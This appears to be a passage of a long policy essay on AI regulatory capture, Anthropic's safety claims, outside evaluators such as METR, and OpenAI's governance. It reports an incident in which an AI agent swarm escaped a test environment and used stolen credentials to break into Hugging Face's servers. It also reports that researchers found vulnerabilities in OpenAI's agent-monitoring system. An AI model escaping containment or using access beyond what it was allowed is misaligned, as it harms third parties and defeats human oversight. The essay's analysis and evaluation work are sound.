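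Licensing imposes delay as well as cost. If a startup has enough cash for a year and waits six months for permission to release its first model, it spends half its money before it can sell anything. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits. A licensing agency can also refuse applicants, and it will probably ask the established companies how to judge whether an applicant is safe.

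Officials rely on those companies because the companies know more about the technology. Dickinson argues that even an agency with good engineers would not know how companies use and adjust their models in practice, so it has to ask them. The companies can then recommend their own procedures as best practice. If officials adopt one as a standard, rivals that build their models differently would have to change their methods to match what the company that suggested it already does.

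Safety rules could also burden open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. These compete with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them and cannot stop people from removing the safeguards. A law that required every developer to watch for dangerous requests would therefore be fairly easy for Anthropic to obey and close to a ban for some of its competitors, even if its drafters never mentioned open models.

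Exemptions weaken much of this argument. If the hypothetical $20 million law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties, the startup would pay nothing and a company just above the line would pay 4% of its revenue. But Ball points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more companies over time, because today's frontier model will soon be ordinary. He would rather regulate the largest firms than particular models. Amodei's answer to Sacks is therefore stronger for revenue thresholds than for thresholds based on how much computing went into a model.

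Dickinson's main example of capture is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the law's language and softened its requirements. Large companies could absorb the remaining costs more easily than small ones. The example supports the point about fixed costs, but it is a poor match for the accusation against Anthropic, because the technology companies tried to weaken a law that someone else had started and did not frighten anyone into passing it.

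### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how sincere and self-interested people end up supporting the same rule. In a 1983 article, he used the example of laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could profit without arguing for them publicly.

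The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI might destroy humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said that month that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

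These critics mostly agree on what to do instead. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written in the week of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, summarises their view that regulators should make frontier technology available to more people. On this view, governments should strengthen defences where AI could help attackers.

Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, but not whether the Baptists are right. A Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even though it makes bootleggers rich. Still, the theory complicates the argument that a company's structure gives people a reason to listen to it. In Yandle's story the two groups are separate, so a listener who doubts the bootlegger can talk to the Baptist. At Anthropic, one chief executive speaks for a company that has both trustees who are supposed to care about the mission and shareholders who want a return.

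If Anthropic supports a rule that would make AI safer and also hurt its rivals, the trustees and the investors will both approve. The trust then gives listeners no extra reason to believe the company, and the same is true whenever a warning is profitable.

### Critics who want more regulation

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, and the linguist Emily Bender have long objected to warnings about superhuman AI. In March 2023 they and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter's hypothetical risks distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose what they build and hold them accountable for it.

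In this view, warnings of catastrophe are partly advertising. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on sceptics who suspect AI labs of exaggerating the danger as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic". A chatbot capable of causing a catastrophe would presumably also be good at office work, such as writing sales reports. The warnings also make the company look indispensable, since hardly anyone outside it has worked on such a powerful system.

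Journalists and officials seem to treat company staff as the natural experts. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which representatives of technology companies supplied 67% of the quotes in the New York Times's AI coverage and civil society supplied 6%. Journalists also tended to call industry insiders "experts" and civil society representatives "sceptics". But companies can use this status to reassure as well as to warn. One policy expert told researchers in 2024 that executives who opposed regulation liked to promote "the builders", engineers who supposedly understood AI too well to be afraid of it.

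The claim that warnings have already distorted legislation is harder to establish. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, while the wording by the debates of December 2023 was more about the safety of AI itself. This change arguably pushed harms to people into the background, but a word count can't show that it did, and the Act's stated purpose still includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

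In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a more careful argument that does not depend on anyone exaggerating. They ask how safety work can influence the law even if it is useful. Their main example is the evaluation, a test of whether a model has some dangerous ability. Developers build voluntary policies around these tests, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more capable.

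A company can say that evaluations are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so its voluntary policy deserves trust. It can also say that evaluations are a young science, so governments should fund more research before they write binding rules. When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Amodei wrote that the youth of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the American government in 2023. More research makes the voluntary policies look more scientific, while governments can put off binding rules.

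Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance so that a wildfire has nothing to burn there. They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its scaling policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. If a safety policy changes nothing for customers, the company gives up little by adopting it, and legislators should be slow to accept it as a substitute for law.

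(Evaluations are only one of their examples. They argue that techniques in which one AI system supervises another can hide the human labour behind a model and make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final law contains a partial exemption.)

Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail or that the companies are insincere. Their evidence is mostly what companies have said, and it doesn't show that a legislature would have passed a stronger law if nobody had invented evaluations. SB 53 is some evidence to the contrary, because it legally required the largest developers to publish the kind of safety policies that developers had been writing voluntarily.

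The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, worries instead about rhetoric that portrays AI regulation as pointless bureaucracy. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls this a "swift and aggressive narrative attack". That description fits Sacks's arguments. He and AI Now both accuse AI companies of bending policy to their interests, but each would regard the other's remedy as part of the problem.

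### What policy experts think the industry wants

One camp uses "regulatory capture" to mean rules that are too strict, and the other uses it to mean rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers both by defining capture as industry influence that leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying is not capture if it fails or produces a good law.

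The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts were American, with a few from Europe and Britain. They included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and they kept the interviews anonymous so people could speak freely. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI and whether any were missing.

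| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward information and publicising favourable examples | 9 |
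| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers reflect the experts' beliefs, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. Even so, agenda-setting's first place is striking. Risk warnings are one way to set an agenda, but the experts also gave other examples, such as companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, or publishing voluntary policies that became the starting point for discussions of law.

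Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were trying to build barriers. One said that AI developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, so they had little to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is a better argument today than it was then.

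The experts offered several explanations for why a company might support regulation anyway. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend money to catch up. This last explanation could help explain why critics accuse Anthropic of wanting both too much regulation and too little, since a company might prefer a law that requires its existing practices and nothing more.

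Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate continues.

### What a motive to exaggerate proves

If a company profits from a warning, the warning deserves less weight, but the profit is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. In the earlier worked example, a warning from a company that profited from it still raised the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger was real from 20% to 27%. If the company warned regardless of what it knew, the estimate would stay at 20%. A warning would lower the estimate only if the company warned more often when the danger was absent than when it was real, and neither camp has suggested a reason for a company to do that.

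People without a company to protect have given the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He and Bengio then joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, so a theory about Anthropic's profits doesn't explain why he signed. LeCun thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken.

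Academics are not perfectly independent. In 10 of the 17 interviews in 2024, interviewees named academic capture as an important channel of industry influence, and one expert noted that companies can support researchers who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A scientist may also enjoy the importance of having helped to invent something dangerous. But a legislator who discounts the companies' warnings completely would still have to answer the scientists' arguments.

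Some warnings also predate the companies. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise at the time. This counts against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots, although they could have found later that the warnings helped sales.

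Companies with just as much at stake have lobbied against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, with tens of millions of dollars to promote what Birhane and colleagues describe as industry-friendly policies. Meta's opposition is easy to explain, because strict rules could have hurt its open-weight models. Brockman's opposition is harder to explain, because OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models, as Anthropic does, and could afford to comply with almost any rule. If strict regulation were such an obvious way to crush competitors, he should be funding efforts to pass it.

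Birhane and colleagues also analysed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the industry or governments skewing the rules or the debate in the industry's favour. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest demands less of it. The researchers are fierce critics of the industry and did not try to measure how often capture succeeds. But if they are roughly right, companies that want favourable treatment usually ask for fewer rules, and they don't need to warn of danger to do that.

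Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres. Amodei denied that he was the main cause, and thought the industry would regain trust by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer. If Baker is right, Amodei's warnings are bad for business, which is another problem for the theory that they are a commercial strategy.

Both complaints could be right, Baker's about the industry and Sacks's about Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic has 30% of a market worth $100 billion, and its warnings shrink the market to $95 billion but raise its share to 40%. Its sales would rise from $30 billion to $38 billion, while its rivals' combined sales would fall from $70 billion to $57 billion. But that would require the warnings to win Anthropic many customers from its rivals, and neither Baker nor Sacks has shown that they do.

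A rule that would profit a company may still be good for the public, so a legislator who rejected every rule that developers liked would also reject good ones. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, some badly designed safety requirements made the final product less safe because the original developer left the safety work to the downstream company. Better-designed requirements raised safety and left both companies better off.

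Capture is still a real risk of regulating AI. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which argues that the industry is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But to refute the case for safety rules, a critic would have to show that capture is likely to do more harm than the rules prevent, and that depends on how dangerous AI is. The warnings were about this same question, so the charge of capture can't settle it.

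This argument is more useful as advice on drafting laws. A legislator who worries about regulatory capture can exempt small companies, ask people outside the industry to write the tests, and look closely at any requirement that matches one company's current practice.

### The accusers' own stakes

Those who accuse AI companies of self-interest often have a financial interest in AI too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral, and startups would be among the first hurt by rules that are expensive to follow. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he accused its competitors with closed models of regulatory capture, and Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time. He has since left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI.

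Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by Andreessen and LeCun. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for an industry's tactic of complaining about capture in order to block regulation. The accusation is easy to make and appeals to people who distrust large companies, many of whom would otherwise support the rules.

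The critics who want more regulation mostly have less money at stake. Gebru's institute and AI Now depend largely on foundations, but they compete for funding and legislators' attention with groups that worry about catastrophe. Yew and Judge have both worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded to keep advanced AI under human control. In their paper, they tell legislators to be warier of the kind of research that such centres do, and the argument deserves a little more credit because it goes against their own interest.

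Ng joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, in 2024. If strict rules would protect Anthropic from open-source competition, they would also benefit Amazon through its investment.

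## The case for believing the warnings but not the companies

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and both left it when he returned. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that companies building advanced AI cannot reliably govern themselves. They wrote that OpenAI had tried an innovative form of self-government, with a mission to benefit all of humanity, but that profit incentives had defeated it. Best of AI's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024) summarises their conclusion that AI can benefit everyone only if governments start to build effective rules.

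Sacks and Andreessen distrust the warnings because of who issues them. Toner and McCauley's argument works even if the warnings are true. If AI is as dangerous as Altman and Amodei say, someone else should decide how much risk their companies may take.

Directors seldom admit that their own board couldn't do its job, so the admission deserves some weight. But it is also convenient for them, since blaming profit incentives lets them avoid the question of whether they handled the dismissal badly.

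A company could misjudge the danger even if money had no influence on its judgment. Suppose the true chance that a new training method causes a disaster is 10%, and five honest companies estimate it at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. Each will use the method only if its own estimate is below 5%. The estimates are right on average, but the only company that goes ahead is the one that underestimates the danger most. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A trust or a controlling charity doesn't remove it, because investors didn't cause the company's mistake.

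### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported. The center published a statement against Amodei's company, Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, with people doing less and less of the work) could escape human control, while racing to build it first. The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

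Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complained that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But Anthropic is fairly open about racing. Its share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next and potentially give the company a competitive advantage, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes.

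The charge about pledges rests mainly on Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. On lobbying, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argues that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens earlier commitments. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), which reports his reasoning, points out that the letter is neither a technical test of Anthropic's models nor a comparison with other developers. The letter's introduction accuses Anthropic's rivals of joining the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it alone portrays itself as a safety company. Someone could sign the letter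 and still think Anthropic is the most careful frontier developer.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. But in October, Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's examples included the weakened scaling policy, $500 billion of deals for computing capacity, and heavy spending on using Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei replied by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including the delayed release of Mythos, the quarrel with the Department of War, strict filtering of biological questions, and a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

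In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Even if every sacrifice was voluntary, Amodei's list is mostly evidence against the accusation that Anthropic is insincere. A company can give up revenue for its principles and still misjudge whether its next model is safe.

### Who signed, and why

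The signatories agree on little else. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of several PauseAI groups signed because they want AI development to stop or slow down. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a prominent accelerationist who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. They could all accept the wording because it repeats Anthropic's warning without endorsing it. Signatories can object to the race if they believe the warning, or to the hypocrisy if they think it is nonsense. Their signatures are therefore evidence that they distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree about the danger.

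Some signatories are experts on how to constrain companies. The economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts, and Lawrence Lessig, Laurence Tribe and Katharina Pistor are well-known legal scholars. The computer scientist Judea Pearl won a Turing Award. Few of the others have worked at a frontier developer, though Gretchen Krueger was a researcher at OpenAI and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. The novelists and pure mathematicians on the list presumably know only what has been publicly reported about Anthropic's unreleased models.

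The National counted at least 80 names on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 by 24 November (*AISN #86*). Anyone can sign through a form on the website, so the later growth is weaker evidence than the original list. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, are not among the roughly 90 names the site displays. They may have disagreed with the new statement, or nobody may have asked them.

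Several signatories have businesses that could gain if Anthropic lost customers or political influence. Babuschkin now runs another AI company, River AI. Verdon's Extropic and George Hotz's tiny corp make AI hardware, and Joseph Jacks runs OSS Capital, which invests in open-source companies. Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, a competitor, in 2023, but he took a salary of one dollar and no shares.

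Thomas Wolf's interests were more mixed. Strict rules could hurt Hugging Face, the company he co-founded, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. But Hugging Face had also been in talks to become one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, and signing is unlikely to have helped those talks.

These interests matter less for some parts of the statement than for others. Anyone can read the prospectus and the scaling policy, whatever Babuschkin's motives. A reader has more reason to be careful about the conclusion that Anthropic's attempt to "amass power" is reckless, because that is a judgement and a competitor would like investors to accept it.

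### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

Amodei had already conceded part of his critics' case. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Amodei's other reason for alarm was an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. Nobody was hurt. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

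He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models without halting their training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believed current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

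The embedded evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei argued, as Toner and McCauley might have, that long safety reports are not enough. Anthropic's already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. Brittney Ball (2026) singled out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

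Others suspected a commercial motive. Experts told the Associated Press that AI companies seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight just before the midterm elections and their share offerings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised much the same objection as Gebru and Bender, citing military AI as a neglected danger. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

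Inviting an evaluator who can publish what the company would rather omit is an odd way to seek publicity, though the timing was certainly good for Anthropic. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and say.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei also wrote that Anthropic tries to stay ahead because a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, since they want to attract the same staff and customers. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

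He still thought that AI could be built safely and that stopping its development was neither feasible nor desirable. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he wrote. He may well mean it, but the promise takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind, and more than a trillion dollars of its market value depends on the company not doing so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried outside verification at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, but METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

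In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its internal research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed the company's researchers. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made roughly two years of progress in one. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration.

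The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That number came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that such answers are hard to calibrate.

METR also read the public August report and a confidential version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

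The two organisations' figures are closer than they look, because they measure different things. METR's 1.9 measures Anthropic's recent progress against its past progress, while the August report compared research done with AI to the same research done without it. If AI caused between half and all of the extra speed, the figure comparable to Anthropic's would be roughly 1.5 to 1.9, still less than 2. So Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true while the report as a whole left readers with too low an estimate, which someone with only the public version could not have found out.

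The understatement is some evidence against the view that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to impress investors. A report on its accelerating research, published three months before it sold shares, would have been a good place to exaggerate. The understatement fits better with a company that wants to reassure people that it can safely continue. However, this is only one report, and its estimate may simply have been cautious because the quantity was hard to measure and changing quickly.

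Anthropic's scaling policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's report may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had already promised to publish its own analysis.

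Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether redactions had affected them. METR added that many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

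Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply.

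Anthropic's reason for removing material is good but hard to test, because a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence would give the same one. METR at least saw what Anthropic removed, so readers can learn something that wasn't in Anthropic's own report, though they learn much less if they don't trust METR.

(Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes.)

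### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

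According to Korbak, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but nobody told him what he had said or when, and nobody put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. They feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal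 would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI declined to describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private. The research leaders said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to embed outside assessors and said the company was finalising the contracts. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement.

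Both sides have a reason to favor their own account. OpenAI would not want to admit punishing people for helping an investigator, and researchers looking for a new job would rather be seen as having lost their last one over a principle. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved could be both breaking a rule on sensitive information and doing useful safety work.

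Other employees don't know which account is right when they talk to evaluators. If they can't tell which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less, and even an evaluator working on site may not notice what they leave out. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow it to interview staff in private.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI had not cut METR off entirely. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They may have done the test before the dismissals.

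### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

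These terms are better than those for the assessment published in November, when Anthropic could redact anything not already public. They also took some bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

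Anthropic says that a proper evaluator needs expertise, economic and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Only METR has the highest level of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. By the company's own standard, SecureBio's silence about a problem would be weak evidence that none existed.

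Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. Suppose an evaluator expects to review ten models from the same company and thinks one harsh report would end the arrangement. If it publishes that report on the first model, it might lose nine chances to catch something worse, so even an evaluator that cares only about the public has a reason to soften its criticism. Readers can't easily tell whether a mild report means the company is careful or the evaluator wants to review the next model.

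A harsh report is more credible for the same reason, so METR's finding that the August report understated the acceleration is easier to believe. METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism in May, since Anthropic gave it much more access in the autumn.

METR has tried to limit other conflicts. It is funded by donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts model access and free usage from the companies, for both its own research and its evaluations. It may also have a motive to sound the alarm. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, partly to track recursive self-improvement, and donors may find that work more urgent if METR reports that recursive self-improvement is close.

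Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank supervisor answers to a public authority, and the bank can't replace one it dislikes. AI developers can refuse access even to a government body. The Financial Times reported that the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The British government said, however, that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would make them much more independent if it also stopped companies from choosing and dismissing them.

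## What nonprofit control has done at OpenAI

METR can work inside OpenAI and Anthropic only as long as the companies let it, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board has had the legal power since 2019 to replace the people who run the business. The board has also dealt with investors whose aims differed from what the charity had promised. Its record is the longest available on whether a body charged with protecting an AI company's mission can constrain the company when a lot of money is at stake.

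### A charity with a capped subsidiary

Donors funded OpenAI in its first years, so its board had no investors to resist. That changed in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new capped-profit company. OpenAI said it expected to offer later investors a lower cap than the first. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

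Accounts differ on how long the caps lasted. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, argued that a $10 billion investment by Microsoft in 2023 removed them, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats them as part of the structure until 2025, but adds that OpenAI had not disclosed their current details. When Altman cited the cap to Congress in 2023, legislators could not look up its terms.

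The charity became very small. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the subsidiary, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that these filings are a poor way to judge whether OpenAI's products serve its mission. But they suggest that the nonprofit had little besides its directors and their legal powers.

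### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Four of the six directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In their announcement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples.

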